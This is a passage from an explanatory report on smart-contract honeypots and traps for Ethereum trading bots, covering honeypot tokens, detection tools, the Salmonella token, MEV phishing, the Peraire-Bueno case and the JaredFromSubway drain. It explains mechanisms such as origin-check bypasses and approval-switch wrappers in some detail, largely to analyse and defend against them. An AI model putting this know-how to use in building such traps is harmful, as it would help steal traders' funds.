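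The 282 confirmed honeypots had caught 240 victims and earned their creators $90,118, or about $320 per honeypot. Only 37% caught anyone, and in 54% of cases the creator gave up and withdrew the bait. Most of the successful ones caught a single victim, and Torres and colleagues suggest that people checked earlier visitors' transactions before sending money. Failed thefts on a blockchain are public, so the first victim's loss can warn others. Comments on Etherscan may also have warned people. Of the 20 honeypots that caught someone and attracted comments, only four succeeded after the first comment appeared. Even so, four different honeypots caught the same address.

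Honeypots that used the same technique could have very different code. Among those that used hidden state updates, the similarity between two programs ranged from 11% to 98%, so searching for copies of known honeypots would have missed many of them.

A classifier from 2019 learned from how contracts were used as well as from their code. *Vulnerability and Transaction behavior based detection of Malicious Smart Contracts* (2021) reports that the classifier's features included the number and value of a contract's transactions, and that its training data covered 16,163 accounts, of which 295 were honeypots. It achieved an AUROC of 0.968, meaning it ranked a random honeypot as more suspicious than a random other account about 97% of the time.

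That is a good ranking, but honeypots made up less than 2% of the data. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the other accounts, it would raise about 317 false alarms, more than the number of honeypots. The labels also came from HoneyBadger's list, so the score doesn't show whether the classifier could find honeypot types that HoneyBadger has no rule for. Transaction history takes time to build. Half of the successful honeypots caught their first victim within 16 hours, and since most caught only one, a warning based on that victim's transaction would usually come too late.

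### How a token stops its buyers from selling

Victims of honeypot tokens need no skill, because a buyer only has to want the token and a bot only has to find it. In *Why Trick Me*, Gan, Wang and Lin (2023) sorted the traps by what happens to the buyer and looked for each type in 10,000 randomly chosen pools on the exchange Uniswap. Some pools had more than one type. The last column follows from how each type works.

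| Type | What happens to the buyer | Pools | Would buying and immediately selling in a simulation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid buy | Pays, but receives few or no tokens | 2,395 | Yes |
| Unauthorised transfer | Receives tokens, which the owner later removes | 5,083 | No |
| Cannot sell | The sale fails | 5,104 | Only if the block is already active |
| Invalid sell | The sale goes through but returns almost nothing, or the contract allows only tiny sales | 3,216 | Only if the tax or limit is already active |

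VAULT, the October 2022 token whose 33 buyers received nothing, was an example of an invalid buy. Gan and colleagues traced an unauthorised transfer in which the creator of a token called LAYER set each buyer's balance to zero after the purchase, while using another account to keep buying and push up the price. The function that emptied the balances had a name suggesting that it moved tokens to another blockchain.

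Creators also disguise the code that blocks sales. Huynh and colleagues describe tokens that allow a sale only under a condition that can never be true, and others that make the sale crash by dividing by zero. Both can pass for programming mistakes, which helps to hide the trap, whereas the apparent mistake in a honeypot contract is the bait.

### The Squid Game token

The best-known honeypot token was named after *Squid Game*, a Netflix series it had no connection to. Its creators said players would need it for an online game due to start in November 2021. The token traded at about one cent on Tuesday, October 26, and had reached $11.16 by Friday afternoon, Fortune (2021) reported. The article also mentioned a warning from the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap that several holders had been unable to sell.

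The price kept rising, and early on November 1 it jumped to $2,856, according to Fortune. Five minutes later it was below one cent, after the developers sold their own tokens. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden restriction in the contract that stopped ordinary holders from selling to the exchange pool but exempted the developer's address.

The hidden block on sales trapped buyers' money and also attracted more buyers. When almost nobody can sell, each new purchase raises the price further, and the chart looks better than an honest token's. The Block's *Unofficial Squid Game token crashes 99% as devs dump for $12 million* attributes the token's rise to the blocked sales. News coverage added to the attraction, and CoinMarketCap's *'I Lost Everything'* blames articles that reported the soaring price without making clear that the token was unofficial.

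The Block estimated that the developers took $11.9 million, based on the 22,328 BNB they received for their tokens. Citi Newsroom cites a much lower estimate of $3.38 million from the technology site Gizmodo.

An agent that treated attractiveness as a warning would have had good reason to avoid the token. A nine-hundredfold rise in three days is rare among legitimate tokens, and people had publicly reported failed sales before the collapse. A buyer who looked only at the price would have seen the rise as a reason to hurry.

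### How common honeypot tokens are

Gan and colleagues found at least one kind of trap in 8,443 of their 10,000 pools. This probably overestimates fraud, because their method can't distinguish a trap from a legitimate power to block accounts, such as the one in USDC, a widely used digital dollar. They also gave no false alarm rate. The figure isn't weighted by money, so an unused pool counts as much as a busy one.

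Other counts are much lower, partly because they measure different things. The security firm Dedaub scanned 100 tokens created on Ethereum within a day. Dedaub's *ERC 20 on Ethereum*, which covers 2025, reports that about 8% had functions for blocking or permitting particular addresses and nearly 16% could charge a tax on trades. Neither feature proves fraud, and the scan didn't test whether anyone could sell the tokens.

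For 2026, Wu and colleagues took the first 50 contracts with public source code from a stretch of about 6,000 Ethereum blocks and kept the 48 they could analyse. They inspected these manually and found 25 traps, 20 of which could restrict transfers. Their definition of a trap covers more than honeypot tokens, including tokens whose owner can create an unlimited supply.

Cernera and colleagues studied a larger sample than either of these. They simulated sales of 2,121 tokens that Telegram channels had promoted between May 2021 and January 2025, and found that 1,492 of them, or 70%, were honeypots. The channels had told their followers that they were organising a pump-and-dump, in which everyone buys a token together and tries to sell before the price collapses. At first most promotions were genuine pump-and-dumps, but 94.5% of the genuine ones took place before June 2022, and almost every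 promotion after that was a honeypot.

The switch made financial sense for the organisers, who profited from 99.3% of the honeypot promotions, by $2,721 on average, and took more than $7 million in total. The earlier honeypot contracts had succeeded only 37% of the time. In a genuine pump-and-dump, early buyers (who probably included the organisers) made money only 60% of the time because anyone could sell before them, whereas a honeypot stops ordinary buyers from selling. Accounts working with the creators made 93% of all sales by value, so the trading history showed many successful sales that an ordinary buyer could not have made.

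Half of these tokens were active for a day or less, and the organisers often used the proceeds of one to pay for the next. *The Proliferation of Honeypot Contracts in Web3*, by the blockchain security firm CertiK, links a single address to between 41 and 52 new honeypots a month from June to September 2023. A blacklist of known honeypot tokens is of little use against creators who work that fast.

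The sniper bot in the earlier example, which buys every new token, should stop buying once traps exceed about two thirds of listings. The share of traps is slightly above that limit among the Telegram tokens and below it among the 48 Ethereum contracts, though neither sample represents all new tokens.

### What a test sale catches

The most direct way to find out whether a token can be sold is to simulate a sale. HoneyCheck, built by Cernera and colleagues, copies the blockchain at a chosen moment and creates a new account with some money. The account buys a small amount of the token, gives the exchange permission to take it, waits, and tries to sell. At each trade, the tool compares what the account received with the amount predicted by the pool's formula. The comparison is needed because 206 of the honeypots let every step succeed but took more than 90% of the money or tokens as a fee.

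This method doesn't depend on understanding the code, so misleading names and fake programming mistakes don't affect it. HoneyCheck caught 90% of 1,859 tokens that Huynh and colleagues had labelled as honeypots. It raised no false alarms on 967 tokens from a list that the exchange PancakeSwap had reviewed. Reviewed tokens are an easy test, however, and the result doesn't show how often the tool would wrongly reject a legitimate, newly launched token.

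Two commercial services identified far fewer of the 1,492 Telegram honeypots: Honeypot.is found 856 and GoPlus 138. Both services test a token in its current state, and many creators had already emptied the pool or lifted the restrictions by the time of the test. Late testing seems to explain most of Honeypot.is's shortfall, because it caught 87% of the tokens from Huynh and colleagues, close to HoneyCheck's 90%. GoPlus caught 60% of those tokens.

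A token can also pass if it is tested too early. Some contracts record when each buyer bought and block that buyer from selling once a few seconds have passed, so HoneyCheck caught another 191 tokens by waiting ten seconds. Waiting up to ten minutes revealed no others.

Waiting doesn't help if the trap depends on something the owner has yet to do. Many tokens have an owner-only switch that might raise the tax on sales to 100% or add a buyer to a blocklist. Until the owner uses it, the token can be sold, and a simulation will correctly show that. Cernera and colleagues acknowledge that HoneyCheck can't detect blocklists that the owner fills in after the purchase. They argue that such traps cost more and are harder to run at scale, because the owner has to keep adding new buyers. Their data came from HoneyCheck, so it can't show how common these traps are.

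Gan and colleagues addressed delayed traps by continuing to test tokens after people bought them. Their system simulates a sale from each buyer's address in later blocks and checks whether tokens have left the buyer's balance without permission. This can reveal a trap once the owner has switched it on, but with blocklists and unauthorised transfers, someone has to lose money first, so the system can protect only later buyers.

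### Looking for the switch in the code

TrapHunter, built by Wu and colleagues, looks for the owner's switch before anyone flips it. It finds where a token's code differs from a standard, trusted version. It also links each function to others that can change its behaviour. For example, it links a transfer function that checks a blocklist to the function that lets the owner add names to that list. A language model then classifies each difference as a likely trap or a legitimate feature. Finally, TrapHunter tests the suspicious cases on a copy of the blockchain. For a suspected block on sales, it makes a transfer, flips the switch and tries the same transfer again.

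Wu and colleagues report that, on 269 contracts with known traps, 82% of TrapHunter's detections were correct and it found 85% of the traps, averaged over three language models. For transfer restrictions, 90% of its detections were correct and it found 92% of the restrictions, while an older tool, Pied-Piper, found only 36%. TrapHunter did worst on balance tampering, where only 28% of its detections were correct, because some legitimate tokens also adjust their holders' balances directly.

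On the 48 recent Ethereum contracts, TrapHunter flagged all 25 traps but also 6 of the 23 harmless contracts. An agent that followed its advice would have turned down about a quarter of the honest tokens. Some false refusals are hard to avoid with this approach because a switch shows only what the owner can do. USDC's owner can block accounts too, and many honest projects block trading until an initial sale is over. Replaying the switch confirms that it works, but the language model still has to judge whether the owner means to abuse it.

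TrapHunter is also too slow for sniper bots, which buy within seconds of a listing. It takes two and a half to fifteen minutes per contract, depending on the language model, and it needs source code, which Cernera and colleagues could obtain for only 65% of the Telegram tokens. A buyer willing to wait can use both kinds of check, but a bot whose profit depends on being first has time for a quick simulation at most.

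Blockchains can also prevent token creators from writing their own transfer code. On Solana, a rival to Ethereum, standard tokens all run on one shared program. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026) explains that creators there can't add code to block sales or change taxes, so fraudsters rely instead on how they trade and manage the token. Cernera and colleagues suggest that stricter token standards could have a similar effect on Ethereum, but only if exchanges and wallets widely adopted them.

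## Traps for trading bots on Ethereum, 2020 to 2025

On Ethereum, adversaries also baited the bots that searchers use to collect MEV. These traps took much larger sums from a few victims, whereas the Telegram honeypots took small sums from many people.

These bots are easy to bait even though their owners try to hide how they work. *Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, Yaish and colleagues, 2025) examines 6,554 MEV bot contracts whose owners had not published the source code. Six of the ten busiest had code so scrambled that a standard analysis tool could follow less than a tenth of it. But the blockchain records every trade a bot makes, and the bot's rule is usually easy to guess: take any trade that leaves it with more money. An adversary can test the guess by posting an order and seeing whether the bot reacts.

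The bots also have almost no time to investigate an offer. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and a searcher who hesitates loses the trade to someone else. Competition also leaves them thin margins, so they try to save on gas, the fee Ethereum charges for computation, and safety checks cost gas. The security firm Zellic examined one of the largest bots, which grossed about $1,000 a day, and found that a gas-saving shortcut would have let an outsider skip the owner's checks and take the contract's tokens. (It held only $14 worth at the time, and Zellic left them there.)

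Trading bots hold a lot of money because they need capital to buy enough of a token to move its price. In the largest theft that Yang and colleagues found, a bot lost 250 ETH, worth about $636,000.

### A sandwich trade in round numbers

Suppose an exchange pool holds 36 ETH and 1,000 tokens, and someone posts an order to spend 5 ETH. Ignoring fees, the order would buy 122 tokens if nobody interfered. The sender has agreed to accept as few as 100, in case the price moves before the order goes through. A sandwich bot uses up that leeway by buying first.

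| Step | ETH in the pool | Tokens in the pool | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 1,000 | |
| Bot buys | 40 | 900 | Bot pays 4 ETH for 100 tokens |
| Other trader buys | 45 | 800 | Trader pays 5 ETH for 100 tokens |
| Bot sells | 40 | 900 | Bot receives 5 ETH for its 100 tokens |

The bot gains 1 ETH, and the other trader gets 22 fewer tokens. If that trader had insisted on at least 122 tokens, the bot's purchase would have made the order fail, and the bot would have gained nothing. Sandwich bots therefore look for orders whose senders will accept a bad price. Bait for these bots imitates a careless trader's order, much as honeypot contracts imitated a careless programmer's code.

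### Salmonella

According to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich*, Nathan Worsley, a bot trader and the chief technology officer of LocalCoin Swap, released two tokens, Salmonella and Listeria, in March 2021. Salmonella worked normally for Worsley's own addresses. For anyone else, it delivered only a tenth of the tokens, but its log (a record that other programs use to track transfers) showed the full amount.

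Worsley set up a Uniswap pool pairing the Salmonella token with ETH, then posted orders to buy Salmonella. Worsley priced the orders using the same calculation that sandwich bots use to find targets, so each one looked profitable to attack. The orders accepted bad prices, and their low fees kept them waiting in the public queue where bots could see them.

In the example above, a bot attacking such an order would pay 4 ETH for 100 tokens but receive only 10. If it trusted the log, it would then try to sell 100 tokens, and the sale would fail. Its 4 ETH would stay in the pool, where Worsley could collect it.

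The main victim was Ethermine, a mining pool that had announced its own MEV trading that same week. Miners assembled Ethereum's blocks until validators took over in September 2022, so Ethermine could put its trades exactly where it wanted in the blocks it mined. This gave it an advantage over other traders but didn't protect it from a token that delivered too little.

Reports differ on how much the traps earned. CoinDesk reported 130 ETH, or about $250,000. Worsley described two large hits on Ethermine, one of just over 68 ETH and another of 35 ETH a few hours later, for a total of about 103 ETH. CoinDesk's figure covers both tokens, so some of the remaining 27 ETH may have come from Listeria. Salmonella also caught about 17 other sandwich contracts for smaller amounts, though CoinDesk attributes the whole sum to Ethermine's bot. The published figures aren't detailed enough to explain the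 difference.

Worsley kept the trap running for a couple of days and caught more bots, but the income soon fell as traders adjusted their bots to detect tokens like Salmonella. Worsley was unapologetic, compared the episode to poker, and told CoinDesk that the other players "sat down at the table intending to take all of my chips".

Salmonella was easy to detect once traders knew what to look for. Its log was false, but it recorded balances accurately, so a bot could have exposed it by comparing its own balance before and after a purchase.

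### Traps that behave well in simulation

A bot that simulates all three trades on a copy of the blockchain will see that it ends up with 10 tokens and that its sale fails. It can then drop the trade without losing anything. Zellic says modern bots use such simulations to deal with Salmonella.

Zellic also describes a safeguard in which a bot's contract pays the builder (a specialist who assembles blocks) for including a trade only if the trade makes a profit. The builder then has no reason to include a losing trade, which can save the bot even when its simulation was wrong.

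The next traps were designed to pass a searcher's simulation. A token's code can look up some facts about the block it is running in, and these may differ between the simulation and the real blockchain. In one example Zellic cites, a malicious token could use this difference to deliver the full amount in simulation but only a fraction in the real block. It could also pay the builder itself, so that the builder would still include the victim's losing purchase. Some honeypot contracts had used a similar trick years earlier, paying out on Ethereum's test networks but not on the real one. Zellic does not say how many traps worked this way or how much money they took.

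As a defence, a bot can trade through a smart contract that compares its balance before and after the trade and cancels the whole transaction if the balance has fallen. This is part of the reason many searchers trade through contracts. The check runs during the real transaction, so a trap can't pass it just by appearing harmless in a simulation.

Cancelling a transaction when the result is bad protects arbitrage (buying on one exchange and selling on another) better than it protects a sandwich. An arbitrage bot can buy and sell within a single transaction, so it can undo both. A sandwich bot can't, because somebody else's transaction has to come between its purchase and its sale. It can cancel the purchase if some of the tokens don't arrive, which would have been enough to stop Salmonella, but it can't make the purchase depend on a sale that hasn't happened yet.

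Sandwich traders therefore send their trades as a bundle, a list of transactions that the builder is supposed to include in full and in order, or not at all. This is an instruction to the builder, and it can fail if other people obtain the bundle's contents. Sometimes the network produces two competing blocks and discards one, which leaves the bundles in the discarded block for anyone to read. Another bot can then take the sandwich trader's purchase without the rest of the bundle and place its own trades around it. In one case that Zellic mentions, the attacker made only 0.4 ETH. Sandwich bots responded by making their transactions fail in any block other than the intended one.

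### How MEV phishing works

Salmonella could take only the money that a bot spent on it, but MEV phishing can take much more because it uses the trade to run hostile code while the bot's contract is vulnerable.

A searcher usually keeps money in a bot contract and controls the contract by sending transactions from an ordinary account. The contract therefore needs a way to reject instructions from strangers. It can check two addresses: the origin, which is the account that started the whole transaction, and the caller, which is the account or contract that called it directly. During a trade, the searcher calls the bot contract, the bot contract calls an exchange pool, and the pool calls the token. The caller changes at every step, but the origin is always the searcher's account.

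Many bot contracts decide whether to carry out an instruction by checking only the transaction's origin, which is the account that started it. This stops a stranger from instructing the contract directly, because the stranger's address would be the origin. But it doesn't stop an instruction that arrives during a transaction started by the searcher, the bot's operator. An adversary can plant a profitable-looking trade that leads through a hostile contract. When the bot takes the trade, the hostile contract calls the bot contract with an instruction to transfer its tokens to the adversary. The origin is still the searcher, so the instruction passes the check.

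Programmers have known about this weakness since at least 2016. A bot can check the caller instead, but approving a single caller isn't enough, because the bot also has to accept some calls from contracts that don't belong to its owner. For example, a Uniswap V3 pool calls the trader's contract at the end of a swap to collect the tokens it is owed. There are many such pools, and other exchanges and lending services make similar calls.

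Yang and colleagues give a stricter check for Uniswap V3. The bot calculates the address that a genuine pool for those two tokens would have and compares it with the caller's address. This takes more computation than looking up the origin. A bot that also trades through other services needs suitable checks for them too.

They describe three forms of the attack, which differ in where the adversary puts the hostile code.

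| Form | Where the hostile code is | How the bot reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | In a token the adversary created | The bot trades the token |
| Pool | In a fake exchange pool for ordinary tokens | The bot trades through the pool |
| Refund address | In a contract that receives a payment from the bot | The bot takes a trade from a service that requires a refund |

Most of the hostile tokens attacked only when a transaction came from a particular searcher's account. A test from a newly created account, such as the one HoneyCheck uses to look for honeypot tokens, could therefore find nothing wrong. A searcher would have to simulate the trade from the bot's real account and check all its balances, because checking only the trade's profit might miss the loss of an unrelated token.

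Searchers can also refuse tokens that don't strictly follow the ERC-20 standard, but the refund form of the trap gets around this because it uses only ordinary tokens. It relies on services such as BackRunMe, through which people share their orders with searchers. An order moves the price, a searcher profits from the movement, and part of the profit goes back to an address the sender chose. If that address belongs to a contract, the refund can trigger the contract's code. A searcher may have carefully checked the token and the pool without considering the refund a risk.

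### The search for attacks that had already happened

Yang and colleagues looked for past attacks in 65,758,934 transactions that people had sent to the 6,554 bots between January 2021 and May 2025. They first selected transactions in which an unfamiliar contract called the bot, and tokens then left the bot's account or the bot gave someone permission to move them. This left 164,404 candidates, too many to check by hand, so they kept only the cases in which a function that only a particular exchange should call had been called by something else.

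This left 104 transactions, and manual checks confirmed that all were attacks. The researchers attributed an account to an attacker only if it had no earlier dealings with the victim, almost all its activity concerned the attack, and it had created malicious contracts for the purpose. The attackers used 50 malicious contracts against 36 bots. The token form accounted for 101 attacks and the pool form for 3. The researchers found the refund form in a separate search for contracts that had no good reason to call a bot.

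All 104 attacks got past a check on the origin. Together they took about $2.76 million, an average of roughly $26,500 each, although the largest accounted for nearly a quarter of the total. The earliest was in July 2021 and the latest in April 2025, more than a year before the JaredFromSubway bot was drained. Only three had been publicly reported.

The true total is probably higher. Yang and colleagues used narrow filters to find cases they could confirm, and they don't know how many attacks they missed. They didn't check most of the 164,404 candidates individually, and the unchecked ones may include attacks that followed a different pattern.

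Scrambling a bot's code to keep it secret can hurt the bot's owner by hiding flaws from security tools. On July 1, 2024, an attacker used a token called Destroyer Inu to take 22 ETH, worth $51,056, from a bot with scrambled code, which the attacker evidently understood well enough to exploit. Mythril, a common security tool, detected the origin check but rated the problem as low risk because the scrambling hid the code that moved the money.

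### Finding the weakness before an attacker does

Yang and colleagues built SKANF, a detector that could have found many of these weaknesses in advance. It looks for faults in the bot, so the bot's owner doesn't have to recognise the bait. SKANF first untangles the scrambled parts of the bot's code so that it can follow every possible path. It then searches from the bot's past transactions for places where an outsider could control a token transfer. Finally, it attempts the theft on a private copy of the blockchain.

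SKANF identified 1,046 of the 6,554 bots as vulnerable and completed a theft from 394 of them. Of these thefts, 141 required the attacker to control the transaction's origin, for example by luring the searcher into starting the transaction. The researchers estimated potential losses of $10.6 million, based on the highest balances the bots had ever held. At the balances on June 5, 2025, the thefts would have taken about $566,000.

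SKANF flagged 27 of the 36 bots that attackers had robbed, and those 27 accounted for $2.45 million of the losses, or 89%. Three older tools, including Mythril, flagged none of the 36. SKANF missed the other nine because of faults in the software it was built on, which failed to process four of the contracts and wrongly ruled out the dangerous path in the other five.

Searchers could have saved the $2.45 million if they had run SKANF in time and then fixed their bots or moved the money out. The figure doesn't measure how well SKANF would work against other kinds of trap, because SKANF looks for the weakness these victims had in common.

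Repairing the bot reduces how much it can lose on every trade. If a bot expects to gain 0.1 ETH from a trade but could lose 250 ETH, it should accept only if the chance of a trap is below 0.04%, or about one in 2,500. If the repaired bot can lose only the 4 ETH it spends, it can accept the trade when the chance of a trap is below about 2.4%.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

All the traps described so far put something harmful in a token, a pool or a refund address. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno instead took about $25 million from sandwich bots by changing the order of events after the bots had committed to their trades.

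The scheme depended on MEV-Boost, software that Flashbots had introduced in 2022 and that about 90% of validators used, according to the indictment. MEV-Boost lets validators leave the ordering of transactions to builders. Searchers send bundles to a builder, who puts together a block and passes it to an intermediary called a relay. The relay shows the validator a short summary of the block, called a header, and the amount the validator will earn from the block. It reveals the transactions only after the validator has signed the header.

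Prosecutors alleged that the brothers set up 16 validators, each requiring a 32 ETH deposit, and targeted three searchers. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) summarises the indictment's claim that they first used bait transactions to learn how the searchers' bots traded. On April 2, 2023, when one of their validators was due to propose a block, they posted eight orders as lures, which the bots prepared to sandwich.

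The validator then sent the relay a false signature, and a bug caused the relay to reveal the transactions anyway. The brothers let the bots' purchases go ahead but replaced their own eight purchase orders with sales of the same tokens. The bots had spent about $25 million on tokens they could no longer sell for anything close to that amount.

In the earlier example, the bot spends 4 ETH on 100 tokens, which leaves 40 ETH and 900 tokens in the pool. It expects the next trader to spend 5 ETH. If the next transaction is instead a sale of 900 tokens, the seller takes 20 ETH and the price collapses, so the bot could sell its 100 tokens for only about 1.05 ETH. Without the bot's purchase, the seller would have received about 17 ETH, so the extra 3 ETH or so came from the bot.

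The real trades were much more lopsided. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes one that prosecutors presented at trial, in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for $8.25 worth of a token called Shiba Inu. The purchase made sense only as the first part of a sandwich that was supposed to return the money moments later, and the bot could not control whether the rest would happen.

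Testing the tokens would not have revealed the trap, because the danger came from the validator. Requiring the trades to happen in the intended block wouldn't have helped either, since the brothers' validator was responsible for that block. However, the vulnerability was easier to fix than the problem of malicious tokens. Axios' *DOJ busts two brothers for complex $25M Ethereum exploit* (2024) reports that Flashbots updated its software shortly after the exploit was discovered.

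### From indictment to acquittal

In May 2024 prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice described the scheme as an attack on the integrity of the blockchain in its press release, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. DL News called the case the first criminal prosecution to centre on MEV.

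The brothers' lawyers replied that the victims were predatory traders whose bots manipulated prices at other users' expense. In *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), they argued that the bots lost the money through their own trades and that the brothers never told the searchers anything false. They added that no rules or terms of use forbade what the brothers did, and that anybody could read the code that made it possible. The memorandum also cites Worsley's Salmonella episode in its argument that the brothers had no fair warning that outwitting such bots could be a crime.

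The defense lawyers also disputed parts of the prosecutors' technical account. Prosecutors alleged that the bots' bundles were coded so that the purchases would go through only if the lure orders came next. The lawyers argued that, in that case, the purchases should have failed once the lures were gone. They also denied the indictment's claim that the tokens were hard to sell, writing that they were widely traded on several exchanges.

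The argument that the victims were themselves predatory has some force as a moral defence, since sandwich bots take money from ordinary traders, but it doesn't establish that taking money from the bots is lawful. The lawyers' main legal argument was that fraud requires a lie that matters to someone's decision. They didn't claim that anything the code permits must be legal.

Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025, because the jury could not agree on a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Jurors had told her that they were under stress, some had cried and many had not slept. The brothers then asked Clarke to acquit them or dismiss the charges, and in December the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, asked to file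 a brief supporting them.

On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers on all counts. Their validator had signed a header with two important fields set to zero, the falsehood that might have supported a fraud conviction. But the relay never checked those fields, so the false values "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", according to the opinion as quoted by Chowdhary. The money laundering charge depended on the fraud, so it failed too.

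The eight lure orders look a lot like the cancelled orders that spoofers use on futures exchanges. Under the US ban on spoofing, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone made a false statement. Judge Clarke found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions and noted that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to the Reuters report *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, published in The Jerusalem Post.

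Clarke decided only whether the evidence could support the charges prosecutors had brought. She left open whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed some other crime, so the acquittal doesn't make every trap for trading bots legal. There will be no retrial, because she directed the clerk to close the case.

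## The draining of the JaredFromSubway trading bot, June 2026

On June 20, 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from JaredFromSubway, the best-known sandwich bot on Ethereum, after letting it profit from a series of small trades. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a reconstruction by the blockchain security firm Blockaid, describes 66 imitation tokens and rigged exchange pools in which the bot made real profits. To make the trades, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to move its money. Some of those permissions stayed open, and the attacker used them all at once.

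The bot has run since early 2023, and its pseudonymous operator named it after a disgraced spokesman for the Subway sandwich chain. Cointelegraph Research linked it to about 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Torpey's *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (2026). It routinely put up large sums for small gains. In May 2026 it used more than $1.14 million to sandwich Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's trade of a few dollars, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026).

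### How the bot approved the theft

Most of the bot's trades need no approval, because the bot sends tokens to the pool itself. The attacker's tokens required one because they were disguised as wrappers. A wrapper takes in one token and issues another in exchange. The best-known example is WETH (wrapped ether), a form of ETH that follows the ERC-20 standard. The imitation tokens offered one fake WETH for each real WETH deposited. A wrapper has to collect the deposit from the depositor's account, so the bot approved that amount first.

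CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* gives figures for the first trade. One pool priced a decoy token at 1 fake WETH, and another priced it at about 1.35 real WETH. The bot deposited 0.0074 WETH, bought the decoy token in the first pool and sold it in the second for 0.0086 WETH. It gained about $2 in real WETH, which the attacker had put in the second pool. The wrapper took the bot's deposit as expected, which used up the approval.

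The attacker then added a switch, which BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) describes. With the switch off, a wrapper collected the deposit in the ordinary way. With it on, the wrapper left the bot's money where it was, issued the fake tokens anyway and sent the bot a small payment at the end. In round numbers, a trade of 10 WETH might have looked like this:

| | Switch off | Switch on |
|---|---|---|
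| Bot approves | 10 WETH | 10 WETH |
| Wrapper collects | 10 WETH | nothing |
| Bot receives at the end | 10.01 WETH | 0.01 WETH |
| Change in the bot's balance | +0.01 WETH | +0.01 WETH |
| Approval still open | none | 10 WETH |

The bot's balance changes by the same amount either way. The switch also made large bait cheap, because the attacker needed only 0.01 WETH in the pools to pay the bot back, rather than 10.

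According to Blockaid, the amount approved per contract rose from about 0.007 WETH to 0.6, 8.6, 10.1 and finally 92.16. In all, the bot issued 423 approvals in 42 transactions. The last bait came about six blocks, or just over a minute, before the theft and drew six approvals of 92.16 WETH each, worth about $960,000 in total. At 18:49 UTC, a single transaction called all 66 contracts and moved 1,474.58 WETH, 2,870,573 USDC and 2,035,760 USDT (another digital dollar) to the attacker.

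Other analysts confirm the sweep but correct parts of Blockaid's account of what led up to it. Blockaid says even the early approvals stayed open, but CertiK and BlockSec both found that the wrappers used them up. BlockSec counts only about 13 transactions in which approvals stayed open. The pseudonymous developer banteg, whose forensic report The Block summarises, found 16 open approvals of about 92.16 WETH each. Their total matches the amount of WETH stolen, so the smaller approvals contributed little or nothing to the theft.

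Early news reports, relying on Blockaid, said the attacker had spent several weeks deploying the tokens. The first trade and the sweep were just under 21 hours apart, according to CertiK's block numbers. BlockSec dates the start of the attacker's setup to one block before that first trade, so the bot took the bait about 12 seconds after the setup began. CertiK counts 131 fake tokens, of which the attacker activated 66, and 60 of those 66 held approvals from the bot.

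### The $15 million figure

Several outlets and BlockSec reported a loss of $15 million, but BlockSec traced only about $7.5 million on the blockchain and based the larger total on "jaredFromSubway's claim". That claim came from @jaredsmev, an X account that used the bot's name. The Block reports that the account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promotional posts, and that several commentators called it an impersonator.

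BeInCrypto's *Ethereum MEV King “Jaredfromsubway” Speaks Out After Massive $15 Million Exploit* (2026) nevertheless treated the account as the operator's. Antipov's Russian news report, *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* (2026), linked to it as the source for a loss of more than $15 million. BlockSec's *Newsletter* (2026) repeated the figure on July 3, almost two weeks after the theft.

A message sent from the bot's own Ethereum account fits the smaller figure of $7.5 million. It asked the attacker to return 2,150 ETH, which Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* puts at about half of the stolen funds. The attacker had converted the proceeds into about 4,427 ETH, so 2,150 ETH is indeed about half. It would be only a quarter of a $15 million loss. The message is also more likely to come from the bot's operator than a post on X, where anyone can open an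 account in the bot's name, because sending it required the Ethereum account's private key.

The Block found no security firm that had traced more than about $7.5 million in losses, and Halborn, another security firm, gives the same estimate in its *Month in Review*. The operator may have lost money elsewhere, but nobody has identified the transactions. Blockaid reports that none of the funds came back.

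### A return too small to look suspicious

In one early trade that Blockaid describes, the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back about 0.603, for a profit of 0.00112 WETH, or just under 0.19%. A rule that treats returns above 5% as suspicious would have allowed this trade. Almost any rule that still left the bot something to trade would have allowed it too, because bots in a crowded market earn thin margins.

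The 0.0074 WETH trade paid about 16%, and a 5% rule would have rejected it. But that was a $2 profit on a $13 stake, and the attacker, who set the prices, could have started with a narrower gap.

The acceptance rule does better because it compares the gain $g$ with the exposure $L$. A trade is worth taking only if the chance of a trap is below $g/(g+L)$, so the decision depends heavily on what the bot counts as $L$.

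| What the bot counts as its exposure | Amount | Highest acceptable chance of a trap, for a gain of 0.00112 WETH |
|---|---|---|
| The approval in the early trade | 0.602 WETH | 0.19%, or 1 in 540 |
| One of the final approvals | 92.16 WETH | 0.0012%, or 1 in 82,000 |
| Everything the attacker took | about $7.5 million | 1 in 3.8 million |

Blockaid doesn't give the profits on the largest trades, so the lower rows assume that those trades earned no more than the early one. A bot that simulates a trade and finds a profit might assume it can lose only the transaction fee. With a fee of 10 cents against a gain of $2, the limit would be about 95%, and almost every offer would pass.

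The exposure was also easy to underestimate because an approval doesn't set any money aside, so the same WETH can back many approvals at once. While the switch was on, none of the bot's deposits left its account, but sixteen approvals that each looked like the cost of one trade added up to 1,474.58 WETH.

### What the wins were worth as evidence

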